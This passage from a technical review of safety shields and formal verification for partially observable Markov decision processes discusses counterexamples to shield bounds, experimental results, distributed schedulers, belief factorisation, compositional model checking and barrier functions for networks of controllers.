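For a counterexample, suppose the process cycles from $c_1$ to $c_2$ to $u$ and back to $c_1$. Only $u$ is unsafe, there is one action, and the agent sees nothing. The run starts in $c_1$ or $c_2$ with equal probability. With $C = \{c_1, c_2\}$ and $\gamma = 1$, the original shield permits the action in $c_1$ and $u$, where it leads into $C$, and blocks it in $c_2$.

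For $\beta = 0.5$, the action passes at the start because the process is in $c_1$ with probability 0.5. One step later the process is in $c_2$ or $u$, and the action passes again because of the runs already in $u$. The theorem gives a safety probability of at least 0.25 over two steps, but every run reaches $u$ within two steps, so the actual probability is 0.

The bound does hold if the agent can always tell whether it has left $C$, or if the process can never return to $C$ after leaving it. Designers can prevent returns by merging all states outside $C$ into one permanent failure state, as in the translation to the belief MDP. The taxiing model in Scarbro and Mangal's experiments already has a permanent failure state, so the gap probably doesn't affect the bounds they report for it.

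### Failing less often and getting stuck more often

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four problems. TaxiNet is a version of the taxiing task with error rates from real taxiing data. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but only three observations. CartPole is the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. In Refuel, a robot has to avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. A trained controller could solve the original Refuel almost perfectly without a shield, so the researchers stopped the robot from observing whether it has crashed or has any fuel left.

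A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions. When a shield rejected one, the agent took a random permitted action instead, and if there was none, the run counted as stuck. Besides the envelope shield, the researchers tested:

- a *single-belief* shield, which uses the estimated error rates as if they were exact;
- a *sampling* shield, which checks up to 500 possible beliefs instead of the whole envelope;
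- a *latest-observation* shield, which has no memory;
- the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues.

The table gives the percentages of runs that failed and that got stuck, out of 200 runs per entry. The error rates in each run were chosen at random from within the intervals. For each shield that uses a threshold, the table shows the results at the $\beta$ for which it failed least often.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
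|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too large | Too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too large |

On the two problems small enough for the envelope shield, it failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often. It completed slightly more runs on TaxiNet (53% against 49%) but fewer on Obstacle (14% against 31.5%).

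Some of the improvement again comes from ending runs early. Among the runs on Obstacle that didn't get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with a single belief, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. On TaxiNet, the corresponding figures are 32% and 42%.

The support-based shield did badly on TaxiNet because no support was winning. The network confuses positions that need opposite steering, so no action is safe in every state that remains possible. On CartPole, the labels identify the state so accurately that all the shields that could run did about equally well.

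Designers who care more about finishing the task would choose differently. With thresholds set to maximise completed runs, the single-belief shield completed 63% of runs on TaxiNet and 42% on Obstacle, while the envelope shield completed 53% and 31%. On Refuel, the shield without memory did best, completing 97% of runs with 3% failures, but its threshold was only 0.5, so it blocked very little.

The researchers also searched for error rates within the intervals that would cause the most failures. Under these rates, the envelope shield failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. In separate TaxiNet runs with varying interval widths, however, their lowest failure rates were 27% and 29.5%. The envelope shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%. The envelope's benefit on this problem is therefore uncertain, and even its lowest failure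 rates would be far too high for a real aircraft.

The formal bounds held in these tests but were loose. For $\beta = 0.95$, the bound was 0.36 on TaxiNet, where 66% of runs avoided failure, and 0.28 on Obstacle, where 94% did. These percentages include stuck runs, since an agent that stops in a safe state hasn't failed.

The envelope is too large partly because it stores only a range for each state and partly because it lets the error rates change at every step. To measure the effect on TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared each action's score under the envelope with its lowest score among a sample of possible beliefs. The envelope's score was lower by about 0.06 on average when the sampled error rates stayed fixed during a run, and by about 0.05 when they could change. The real difference may be smaller, because a sample can miss the worst beliefs. But with $\beta = 0.95$ an action has a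 margin of only 0.05, so a difference of this size can easily block it.

Computing time limits the method to small models. On TaxiNet, a check took 83 milliseconds on average with the envelope, 21 milliseconds with sampling and about 9 microseconds with a single belief. The linear programs were impractical for CartPole, with 82 states, and for Refuel, with 344. Sampling worked on all four problems, but it provides no guarantee because it can miss a belief under which an action is unsafe.

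### Comparison with the conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one on a version of TaxiNet that uses the simulated images from the 2025 study. The belief-tracking shields received the network's top prediction at each step, and the conformal shield received the matching set of states. The table shows the results when the error rates are chosen at random from within the intervals.

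| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% hit rate | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% hit rate | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope, $\beta = 0.9$ | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, $\beta = 0.95$ | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At the 99.5% hit rate, the conformal shield had the fewest failures, but it prevented them mostly by stopping the agent. At 95%, the agent never got stuck, but three-quarters of the runs failed. The results were probably this extreme because the shield uses neither the history nor the probabilities of the states in its set. The envelope shield was less extreme but completed slightly fewer runs than the conformal shield did at 95%.

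The experiment assumed that the calibration data matched the agent's behaviour, so it didn't test the conformal shield's main theoretical weakness. A shielded agent that often visited states where the network performs poorly could do worse than these figures suggest. This would affect the envelope shield less, because it has separate intervals for each state.

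## Why joining components creates hidden state

Many systems consist of several components, each with its own controller. Even if each controller observes the full state of its own component, it doesn't observe the full state of the others, so joining fully observed components can produce a partially observed system.

### Composing two MDPs

The *parallel composition* of two MDPs has a state $(s_1,s_2)$ for every pair of component states and an action $(a_1,a_2)$ for every pair of component actions. Its transition probabilities are

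$$P\big((s_1,s_2),(a_1,a_2),(s_1',s_2')\big) = P_1(s_1,a_1,s_1')\,P_2(s_2,a_2,s_2') .$$

In this version, both components move at every step. In others, only one moves at a time, except when the components communicate by taking certain actions together.

For a controller that sees the pair $(s_1,s_2)$, the composition is an MDP. But each component's controller sees only its own component's state, $s_1$ or $s_2$. This differs from a POMDP because two controllers act on different observations. If the designers fix the second controller's policy, the first controller's problem is a POMDP in which the second component's state and memory are hidden.

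A controller can ignore the hidden states of other components if the components never affect each other and each has its own safety requirement. Avoiding collisions, however, is a requirement on the components jointly. In *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning*, Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu model two moving agents as a product of two MDPs. They prevent collisions by deleting every state in which both agents are in the same place, along with every action that might lead to such a state. Suppose one robot is in cell 1 of a corridor and another is in cell 3. Either may move to cell 2, but not both at once. Whether the first robot may move right therefore depends on the second robot's position and action, so a controller that sees only the first robot can't tell whether the move is allowed.

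### A private coin toss

Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, illustrate the problem with an example in which one man tosses a coin and hides the result, and another guesses heads or tails. Only the guesser has a choice to make. In such systems the policy, or *scheduler*, may also decide which component moves next.

A scheduler that sees both components can let the coin land and then choose the matching guess, so the highest probability of a correct guess is 1. A guesser who can't see the coin says "heads" with some probability $g$ that doesn't depend on the result, and is right with probability

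$$\tfrac12\, g + \tfrac12\,(1-g) = \tfrac12 .$$

The all-seeing scheduler can also make every guess wrong, so the lowest probability of a correct guess is 0. For the real guesser, it is again ½. The guesser is in the same position as the robot that has to pass the hazard without looking.

*Late Weak Bisimilarity for Markov Automata* (Eisentraut, Godskesen and colleagues, 2012) shows that the result for an all-seeing scheduler can depend on a detail that no observer would notice. It compares two programs that announce a toss and then print "head" or "tail" with probability ½ each. One program announces the toss before drawing its random number, and the other announces it afterwards. The guesser must commit to a guess when the toss is announced. An all-seeing scheduler is always right with the program that draws first, but it is right at most half the time with the program that announces first,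 because the number has not yet been drawn.

Compositionality fails here because the two programs print the same text with the same probabilities, yet replacing one with the other changes what the whole system can do. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that mixing chance with free choice caused a key difficulty when she and Roberto Segala studied how probabilistic automata combine.

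### Schedulers with limited information

One remedy is to consider only schedulers that the components could actually carry out. A *partial-information* scheduler has to choose alike whenever its observations are the same, as a POMDP policy does. A *distributed* scheduler consists of a separate local scheduler for each component. If $\sigma$ is the history of the whole system and $\sigma_i$ is the part that component $i$ can read, a distributed scheduler for two components has the form

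$$\eta(\sigma) = \eta_1(\sigma_1) \times \eta_2(\sigma_2) ,$$

which means that each component picks its move from its own part of the history, with its own random numbers. In Giro and D'Argenio's model only one component can change a given variable, but others may be able to read it. If the guesser could read the coin, a distributed scheduler could also guess correctly every time.

Their model simplifies earlier work on composition. *Compositional Methods for Probabilistic Systems* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Jhala, 2001) describes a system's behaviour as a set of *bundles*, each a probability distribution over complete histories. The paper divides the state into probabilistically independent regions, so that a simple calculation gives the bundles of the whole system from those of its components.

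Eisentraut and colleagues weaken the test of whether two systems are equivalent so that their two tossing programs pass it. Under the weaker test, replacing a component with an equivalent one preserves the observable behaviour of the whole system, provided the scheduler is both distributed and partial-information.

If only one component moves at a time, the order of the moves can also reveal information. Suppose the guesser can see a clock. After the toss, a scheduler that sees the coin lets the clock tick before the guess if the coin shows heads, and after the guess if it shows tails. The guesser can then always be right, using only what he can see, by saying "heads" if the clock has ticked and "tails" otherwise.

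*On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems* introduces *strongly distributed* schedulers, which restrict how the order of the components can vary. In this class, the worst case may require schedulers that have memory and choose at random. *Switched PIOA* instead handles order by having the components pass around a single token. Whichever component holds the token decides what happens next, so there is no outside scheduler that could leak information.

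### What algorithms can decide

Realistic schedulers make verification much harder. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a set of states under distributed schedulers, or even approximate it to within a given error. Their proof uses the corresponding result for probabilistic finite automata. Intuitively, one component chooses the letters blindly while the other runs the automaton on them.

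If the target is the unsafe set, the lowest safety probability is impossible to compute, as it was for POMDPs. The *lowest* probability of reaching a target is more tractable, at least for a single controller that receives no observations. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) gives a method for approximating it.

Verification is hard even for partial-information policies with no memory, according to the title of a report by Luca de Alfaro cited in *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (2017). Limiting time helps more than limiting the schedulers' memory. *Time-Bounded Reachability in Distributed Input/Output Interactive Probabilistic Chains* (Calin, Crouzen and colleagues, 2010) turns the scheduler's decisions into unknown parameters, much as Junges and colleagues did for finite-state controllers.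 In the coin example, the parameter is $g$, and it cancels out.

*Sobre la verificación automática de autómatas probabilistas distribuidos con información parcial* (Giro, 2010) presents two algorithms that can still settle some cases when there is no time limit. The first computes an upper bound on the probability of failure, and the system is correct if the bound is low enough. The second examines finitely many behaviours that are possible with local information, and the system is incorrect if any of them is unacceptable. For some systems, neither algorithm gives an answer. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* describes a way to tighten the bounds step by step, using counterexamples from standard model checkers.

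### Safety bounds from an all-seeing scheduler

Distributed schedulers are a subset of all schedulers, so a worst-case safety bound proved for all schedulers also holds for the real components, just as a bound for every MDP policy holds for every POMDP policy. Checking against all schedulers can again produce false alarms. Suppose the unsafe event is an intruder guessing a random four-digit code on the first attempt. A scheduler that can see the code guesses it with probability 1, while an intruder who can't see it succeeds with probability 0.0001. Giro and D'Argenio point out that standard tools such as PRISM return a probability of 1.

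Some protocols are safe only because components hide their random choices. Giro gives the example of a consensus protocol in which participants toss coins to decide how to continue. The protocol is guaranteed to be valid only if failures don't depend on the results of the tosses. Protocols for anonymous communication have a similar problem, since a scheduler with access to the secret could reveal it through the order of the messages. Andrés (*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, 2011) calls such full-information scheduling a well-known problem and proposes a restricted class of schedulers to avoid it.

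The tighter bound also assumes that each component's information stays hidden from the others. If an intruder can infer digits of the code from the lock's response time, the figure of 0.0001 is wrong, but the bound that assumes an all-seeing intruder still holds.

A guarantee for the *best* all-seeing scheduler may describe a controller that nobody can build. If the guesser must guess right to avoid an accident, that scheduler is safe with probability 1, but the guesser can't do better than ½ unless the designers let the components communicate.

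### Beliefs about the parts can miss what connects them

Suppose two components each contain a hidden bit that never changes. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A shared sensor then correctly reports that the bits are equal.

The report says nothing about either bit on its own. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the probability of this report was ½, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief about that bit at ½. The same is true of the second bit. The joint belief, however, changes considerably:

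| | Both 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint belief | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Product of the local beliefs | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

If an action is safe only when the bits agree, the joint belief gives it a probability of 1 of being safe, but the local beliefs give ½. Joining the components and translating them into beliefs therefore don't commute, so the result depends on which comes first.

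The error can also make an action look safer than it is. After a report that eight independent bits all agree, each local belief still gives its bit a probability of ½ of being 1. Treating the bits as independent with these probabilities gives only a $2 \times (½)^8 = 1/128$ chance that all eight agree. An action that causes an accident exactly when they all agree would therefore seem 99.2% safe, although it is certain to cause one.

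Unlike the guesser in the coin toss, who lacked information, a controller here could remember the report. The loss comes from reducing the history to two separate beliefs, which don't have room for the report. If each component has ten states, a joint belief consists of 99 independent numbers, while two local beliefs have only 18 between them.

### When the joint belief factors

The joint belief remains a product of local beliefs if all of these conditions hold:

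- **Starts:** the initial states of the components are independent.
- **Dynamics:** given the current states and actions, the components move independently.
- **Actions:** each component has its own actions, which affect only that component.
- **Sensors:** each component has its own sensor, whose reading depends only on that component's state, and the errors are independent.

To see why, start from a belief $b_1(s_1)\,b_2(s_2)$. The numerator in Bayes' rule becomes

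$$\Big[O_1(z_1 \mid s_1')\sum_{s_1} b_1(s_1)P_1(s_1,a_1,s_1')\Big]\Big[O_2(z_2 \mid s_2')\sum_{s_2} b_2(s_2)P_2(s_2,a_2,s_2')\Big],$$

and the denominator splits in the same way. The new belief is therefore the product of the two local updates, and the argument applies again at the next step.

The agreement example breaks only the condition on sensors, but wind can break the condition on dynamics. Suppose each of two robots slips 10% of the time. If they slip independently, both slip at once 1% of the time, but if the same gusts cause all the slips, both slip at once 10% of the time. Each robot on its own behaves the same in both cases, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the difference. Bakirtzis and colleagues place a related restriction on their theorem about combining MDPs, which establishes the defining property of their product only for processes that satisfy a conditional independence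 requirement.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the sensors reveal both states exactly, the joint belief assigns probability 1 to one pair of states, so it factors regardless of how the components interact.

If two components evolve independently, each has its own unsafe states, and each controller acts only on its own component's history, the probability that both stay safe is the product of their separate safety probabilities. For example, if two robots each look once at their own independent hazard and each gets past with probability $0.9$, both get past with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If they instead act on the same reading of the same hazard, both get past with probability $0.9$.

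Factoring solves only part of the problem when a requirement involves both components. For example, the probability that two robots are in the same cell is $\sum_s b_1(s)\,b_2(s)$, which is easy to compute from the two beliefs, but a controller that has only one belief can't compute it.

### Convex sets of beliefs

In an appendix to their work on interval POMDPs, Scarbro and Mangal use category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, to describe the sets of beliefs that come from uncertain error rates. They aim to explain why linear programs suit the problem.

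The central idea is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A mixture of two sensor models whose error rates lie within the intervals also lies within them. For each state and action, the possible joint distributions over the next state and the sensor's label therefore form a credal set. Averaging over a belief preserves this property. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible sensor models, a belief $b$, an action $a$ and a label $z$ lead to the set

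$$\{\, b^{O}_{a,z} : O \in \mathcal{O} \,\},$$

where $b^{O}_{a,z}$ is the updated belief under sensor model $O$.

Scarbro and Mangal then replace the updated set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. They say this is necessary because normalising can destroy convexity. That isn't quite right, because dividing by the total maps straight lines to straight lines, so the set that comes from a single belief stays convex. Convexity can fail if the current belief is also uncertain and the error rates of different states are linked, for example if one rate is always 1 minus another. This case matters because the appendix extends the method from separate intervals to any set of sensor models that linear inequalities can describe.

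Taking the convex hull doesn't make the shield stricter. An action's score is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so the score of a mixture lies between the scores of the beliefs in it. The lowest score over the hull therefore equals the lowest score over the original set.

Scarbro and Mangal consider a single system, but the same reasoning applies to composed ones. A mixture of two product beliefs usually isn't a product. For example, mixing "both bits are certainly 0" and "both bits are certainly 1" equally gives the joint belief from the agreement example. A convex set of joint beliefs can therefore include correlations even if every belief the designers started from treated the components as independent. These extra beliefs don't change the lowest score, but because of them, storing the set as one set of beliefs per component loses information.

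## Building a guarantee for a whole system from guarantees for its parts

When several components run at once, each controller must act without seeing the others' states. Combining their guarantees is easier when the components run one at a time. A robot that crosses a building is in one room at a time, so an engineer can analyse each room separately and join the results at the doors. Whether this works depends on how many doors each room has and whether the robot knows which door it just came through.

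### Why the safest policy for a room can be wrong for the building

*Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems with *string diagrams*, a graphical notation from category theory. Each room is an *open MDP*, an MDP with some states marked as entrances and others as exits. Sequential composition connects the exits of one room to the entrances of the next, and the *sum* puts two rooms side by side without connecting them. Doors can lead both ways, so two rooms without loops can form a loop together.

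If $\mathcal{S}$ is the analysis of a model, compositionality means that

$$\mathcal{S}(\mathcal{A} \,;\, \mathcal{B}) = \mathcal{S}(\mathcal{A}) \,;\, \mathcal{S}(\mathcal{B}),$$

so the analyses of two rooms are enough to compute the analysis of both together. The difficulty is in deciding what the analysis of a room must record. Watanabe and colleagues wanted the best expected reward, but rewards alone don't compose, so they also had to record how likely the robot is to leave by each exit.

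A single best policy per room isn't enough either. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a room with two exits. Under one policy, the robot leaves by the first exit with probability 0.2 and by the second with probability 0.4. Under another, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Under either policy, the robot otherwise fails, for example by falling into a hole.

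Suppose the robot gets through the rest of the building with probability $v_1$ after the first exit and $v_2$ after the second. The two policies then succeed with probabilities

$$0.2\,v_1 + 0.4\,v_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3\,v_1 + 0.1\,v_2 ,$$

so the first policy is better exactly when $v_2 > v_1/3$. With $v_1 = 0.9$ and $v_2 = 0.6$, it wins by 0.42 to 0.33. With $v_2 = 0.2$, it loses by 0.26 to 0.29, even though it gets the robot out of the room more often (60% of the time against 40%). Nobody can tell which policy is safer by looking at the room alone.

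An earlier method assumed that the best policy for each component was part of the best policy for the whole. According to the 2023 paper, this practically forces every component to have a single exit. The paper's algorithm instead collects the results of all relevant memoryless policies for each component. It solved models with about $10^8$ states in 6 to 130 seconds, but the number of policies can grow exponentially with the size of a component.

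### Keeping the whole trade-off

The 2024 algorithm keeps only the *Pareto curve* of each room, the combinations of exit probabilities where no policy can raise one probability without lowering another. Both policies in the example and any mixture of them are on the curve. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two policies leaves by each exit with probability 0.25.

To find the curve, the algorithm gives each exit a weight and uses a standard model checker to compute the policy with the highest weighted total. The result gives an achievable point and a limit that no policy can exceed. Repeating this with other weights encloses the curve between a lower and an upper approximation.

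The algorithm then replaces the room with a *shortcut MDP* that has only the entrances, the exits and a failure state. Each corner of the curve becomes one action. In the example, one action leads to the exits with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 and to failure with probability 0.4, and the other has probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The algorithm joins two shortcut MDPs into a small model of two rooms, computes that model's curve in the same way, and repeats the process until it has covered the building. Watanabe and colleagues prove that exact curves give exact results for the whole system and that approximate ones still give valid lower and upper bounds.

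The bounds can drift apart, however. Suppose the robot leaves the first room by its two exits with probabilities of 0.3–0.4 and 0.2–0.3, and then reaches the goal with probabilities of 0.7–0.75 and 0.6–0.65. Its overall chance is between 0.33 and 0.495. Loops can make this much worse. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and returns the robot to the start with probability 0.99, the overall chance of success is between

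$$\frac{0.001}{1-0.99} = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.009}{1-0.99} = 0.9 .$$

Errors can also vanish, since a bad approximation of a room doesn't matter if the best policy never goes there.

The researchers compared their algorithm with building and solving the whole model at once. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The last two columns give the algorithm's time for two different error tolerances in each room.

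| Model | States | Whole model | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 × 250 large rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | Out of memory | 58 s | 141 s |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 258 s | 11 s | 22 s |
| 250 × 250 dice games, one-way doors | 330 million | Out of memory | 46 s | 88 s |
| 100 × 100 small rooms, two-way doors | 850,000 | 19 s | Timed out | Timed out |

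The largest model consists of copies of 14 different rooms with about 149,000 states between them, so the algorithm analyses each of the 14 once and reuses the result. It performs poorly when rooms have more than three exits, so it fails on the grid with two-way doors.

A fast answer can also be useless. On the dice games, the looser tolerance gave bounds that differed by 1, which left every probability possible, while the tighter one reduced the gap to 0.0007. The gap for the largest model was only $5 \times 10^{-23}$, but probably because the robot almost never reaches the goal. If it crossed each of the 499 rooms on its way with probability 0.9, it would reach the goal with probability $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$.

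### When the robot can't tell which door it used

In an MDP, the robot sees which entrance it came through and can use a different policy for each. A robot that relies on sensors can do this only if it can identify the entrance from its observations.

Suppose that they do, so each entrance produces an observation that no other state produces. When the robot arrives, its belief puts probability 1 on that entrance, so its history no longer matters. If $q_k$ is the probability of leaving the first component safely by exit $k$, and $v_k$ is the best safety probability from the matching entrance, the whole system is safe with probability

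$$\sum_k q_k\, v_k ,$$

just as for MDPs. Each component may still hide its state between the doors. Its Pareto curve then covers only policies that use observations, and computing it is as hard as solving a POMDP, but joining the curves adds no further difficulty.

Recognising the door isn't always enough, because the state includes everything that affects the future. A robot may know exactly where it is but not whether its sensor is stuck, and it then carries that uncertainty into the next room.

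If the entrance is hidden, the next component starts from a mixture of entrances. Take two components that are each safe with probability 0.95. If the second figure holds from wherever the robot enters, the whole is safe with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Now suppose that one safe arrival in ten is at an entrance the robot doesn't recognise as different, and that the policy it uses is safe from there with probability only 0.5. The second component is then safe with probability

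$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905,$$

and the whole with probability $0.95 \times 0.905$, or about 0.86. A different policy might be safe from the unusual entrance with probability 0.95, but the robot doesn't know when to use it.

A more cautious policy might be safe with probability 0.8 from either entrance. Its average probability of safety is lower than the first policy's unless more than a third of arrivals are at the unusual entrance. But if the designers don't know how common those arrivals are, they can guarantee only the lower of each policy's two values. The guarantee for the whole system is then $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ with the cautious policy and $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$ with the first.

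The robot can do better by remembering what happened in the first room. Suppose that, given its history, the two entrances are equally likely in a fifth of the runs, and the robot is certain to be at the usual one in the rest. One arrival in ten is still at the unusual entrance. The robot can use the cautious policy when the entrance is uncertain and the first policy otherwise, which makes the second component safe with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.92$ and the whole system safe with probability 0.874.

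A summary of a component with hidden entrances has to record what each policy achieves from all the entrances together, since the robot must use one policy for all those it can't tell apart. The component before it has to pass on a belief about which entrance the robot is at, and there may be infinitely many such beliefs. The simplest way to avoid tracking them is to find one policy that is safe enough from every entrance. Its lowest safety probability across the entrances is then guaranteed whatever the belief.

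### Shields for separate regions

Safety with probability 1 depends only on which states are possible, so composition seems easier. Carr and colleagues split a POMDP into regions and compute a shield for each. Their simplest example is an 8 × 8 grid divided into quadrants. The robot may move one or two cells at a time, and it can observe only whether it is in a trap, at the goal or somewhere else.

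The method works as follows:

1. **Split the states.** Every state belongs to at least one region $S_i$. The model of a region also includes the states just outside it that the robot could reach in one step. The robot stays in those states for ever once it enters them, because what happens there is another region's responsibility.
2. **Split the requirement.** Each regional model keeps all the bad states that it contains, including those just across the border. If the goal is elsewhere, the region's substitute goal is to cross the border towards a region that leads to it.
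3. **Compute the shields.** For each region, the method finds which actions are safe for each set of possible states. It can do this for all regions in parallel.
4. **Combine them.** If the robot's belief support is $B$ and $B_i$ is the part of it in region $i$, the robot may take only the actions that every shield permits:

$$\nu(B) = \bigcap_i \nu_i(B_i) .$$

For example, if the robot might be in either of two quadrants, it needs an action that both quadrants' shields permit. A shield then checks the next step from every possible state, so no permitted action can lead into a bad state.

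This argument requires each $B_i$ to include states that the robot may have just entered from another region. An estimator that follows only the transitions inside its own region would miss them. Carr and colleagues define such local estimators and claim that together they match the global estimator by construction. But they also describe a safer implementation, which tracks the support on the full model and gives each shield the relevant part.

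The experiments compare the time for one central shield with the total time for the regional ones. The time limit was $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Problem | States in the whole model | Central shield | States per regional model | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Traps, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Traps, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
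| Refuelling, largest grid | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evading a pursuer, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but their results suggest a smaller gain. The largest model of stated size that the regional method solved has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one the central method solved. The regional method also solved the largest pursuit problem, but they list no size for it.

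Learning agents with regional shields caused no violations. During training they completed 75% of runs, while agents with a central shield completed 90% and agents without a shield completed 25%. After training, agents with either kind of shield completed 95%. The violation counts without a shield are identical to those in the group's earlier study, even though that study used six grid worlds and this one used four, so the researchers may have reused them. On the problems too large for a central shield, starting some training runs inside later regions cut the learning time from about 3,500 episodes to 2,000.

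### When two shields have no action in common

The theorem for combined shields proves that no permitted run reaches a bad state. It doesn't prove that the robot always has a permitted action, since a shield that blocks every action also meets this guarantee.

Suppose a robot can wait safely where it is or go through a gate. The gate leads to cell $a$ or cell $b$, which look the same. The only safe move is up from $a$ and down from $b$. The start and $a$ are in one region, and $b$ is in another.

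The first region's shield permits the robot to go through the gate because there is a safe move from $a$, and $b$ is outside the region and isn't a trap. After the robot goes through, one shield permits only "up" and the other permits only "down", so no action satisfies both. A central shield would have forbidden the robot to go through because the support $\{a,b\}$ has no safe action. The regional shields prevent a violation only if the robot can stop where it is, which it can't do in this example.

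The robot can get stuck even when it knows its exact position. The first region's shield treats any state across the border as safe if it isn't bad itself. But that state might be a dead end where every move risks hitting a trap, so the second region's shield permits no action. The robot can also get stuck when it might have just crossed into a region or might already have been in another of that region's states. The region's shield may have a safe action for each state alone but no single action that is safe in both.

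Designers can deal with dead ends by marking a border state as bad if the neighbouring region has no safe policy from it, then recomputing the shields, and repeating this until nothing changes. To stop the shields from disagreeing, they can draw the borders so that the sensors always reveal which region the robot is in. All the states in a support share an observation, so each support would then lie within one region and only one shield would apply. The designers would still have to check that each set of possible entrances has a safe policy. In the grid with traps, supports can cross the borders because ordinary cells look the same in every quadrant.

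Carr and colleagues don't report how often their shields had no action in common. Some of the unsuccessful training runs may have ended this way, but a run also fails if the robot runs out of time. They chose the regions by hand, and suggest automating this by searching for parts of the model with few transitions between them. Such regions should make disagreements between shields rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

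### Barrier functions for networks

Only one region is active at a time, but the cars in a convoy all move at once and continuously influence one another. *Compositional Construction of Safety Controllers for Networks of Continuous-Space POMDPs* (Jahanshahi, Lavaei and Zamani, 2021) builds a barrier function for a network of such interacting subsystems from one function per subsystem. As in other barrier methods, a low value means low risk.

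Each subsystem has a true state $x$, a control input $v$ and an input $w$ from its neighbours. An estimator uses noisy measurements to compute an estimate $\hat{x}$. The estimators also pass one another estimates $\hat{w}$ of the influences between subsystems, so the controllers need to communicate. The local barrier function $B(x,\hat{x})$ depends on both the true state and the estimate. For every $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{w}$ there must be an input $v$ such that, for *every* $x$ and $w$,

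$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{next}}] \le \max\{\kappa B,\; \rho(\|(w,\hat{w})\|^2),\; \psi\} .$$

The order matters because the controller knows only the estimates, so its choice of $v$ must work for every possible true state. The number $\kappa < 1$ makes $B$ shrink, $\rho$ limits the neighbours' effect, and $\psi$ allows for noise. A further condition requires $B$ to be large whenever the subsystem has a large effect on its neighbours.

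For the network as a whole there are no outside influences, so the term with $\rho$ disappears. Suppose we scale its barrier function to be at least 1 in the unsafe region and at most $b_0$ at the start. If $\psi \le \kappa$, the probability of reaching the unsafe region within $T$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-b_0)(1-\psi)^T .$$

With $b_0 = 0.01$ and $\psi = 0.001$, this is about 3% for 20 steps and 64% for 1,000.

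Combining the local functions requires a *small-gain condition*, which prevents disturbances from growing as they travel around a loop. Suppose a disturbance in subsystem 2 is multiplied by at most 0.5 by the time it reaches subsystem 1, and one in subsystem 1 by at most 1.5 by the time it reaches subsystem 2. The product is 0.75, so a disturbance is smaller after one trip around the loop. If the second factor were 2.5, the product would be 1.25 and the condition would fail.

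The condition guarantees that some rescaling brings every influence factor below 1. In the example, dividing $B_2$ by 1.75 changes the two factors to 0.875 and about 0.857. The barrier function for the network is then $\max(B_1, B_2/1.75)$.

The theorem defines the network's unsafe region as the product of the subsystems' unsafe regions, so the network is unsafe only when *all* the subsystems are unsafe at once. A crash between two cars in a long convoy wouldn't count as unsafe. To cover a failure of any one subsystem, the bound would have to use the lowest of the subsystems' rescaled danger thresholds instead of the highest.

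Taking the maximum of the local functions also causes a problem, because the expected value of the largest of several random numbers can be higher than any of their individual expected values. In a similar result for estimation errors by Jahanshahi and colleagues, the network's noise constant is the largest of the subsystems' constants. Suppose ten unconnected estimators each independently make an error of size 1 with probability 0.01 at every step. The formula gives 0.01 for the network, but the expected largest error is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.096. Adding the ten constants gives 0.1, which is a valid bound. Jahanshahi and colleagues say that the proof of this result follows the same reasoning as the one for barrier functions, so both results need a correction when several subsystems are noisy.

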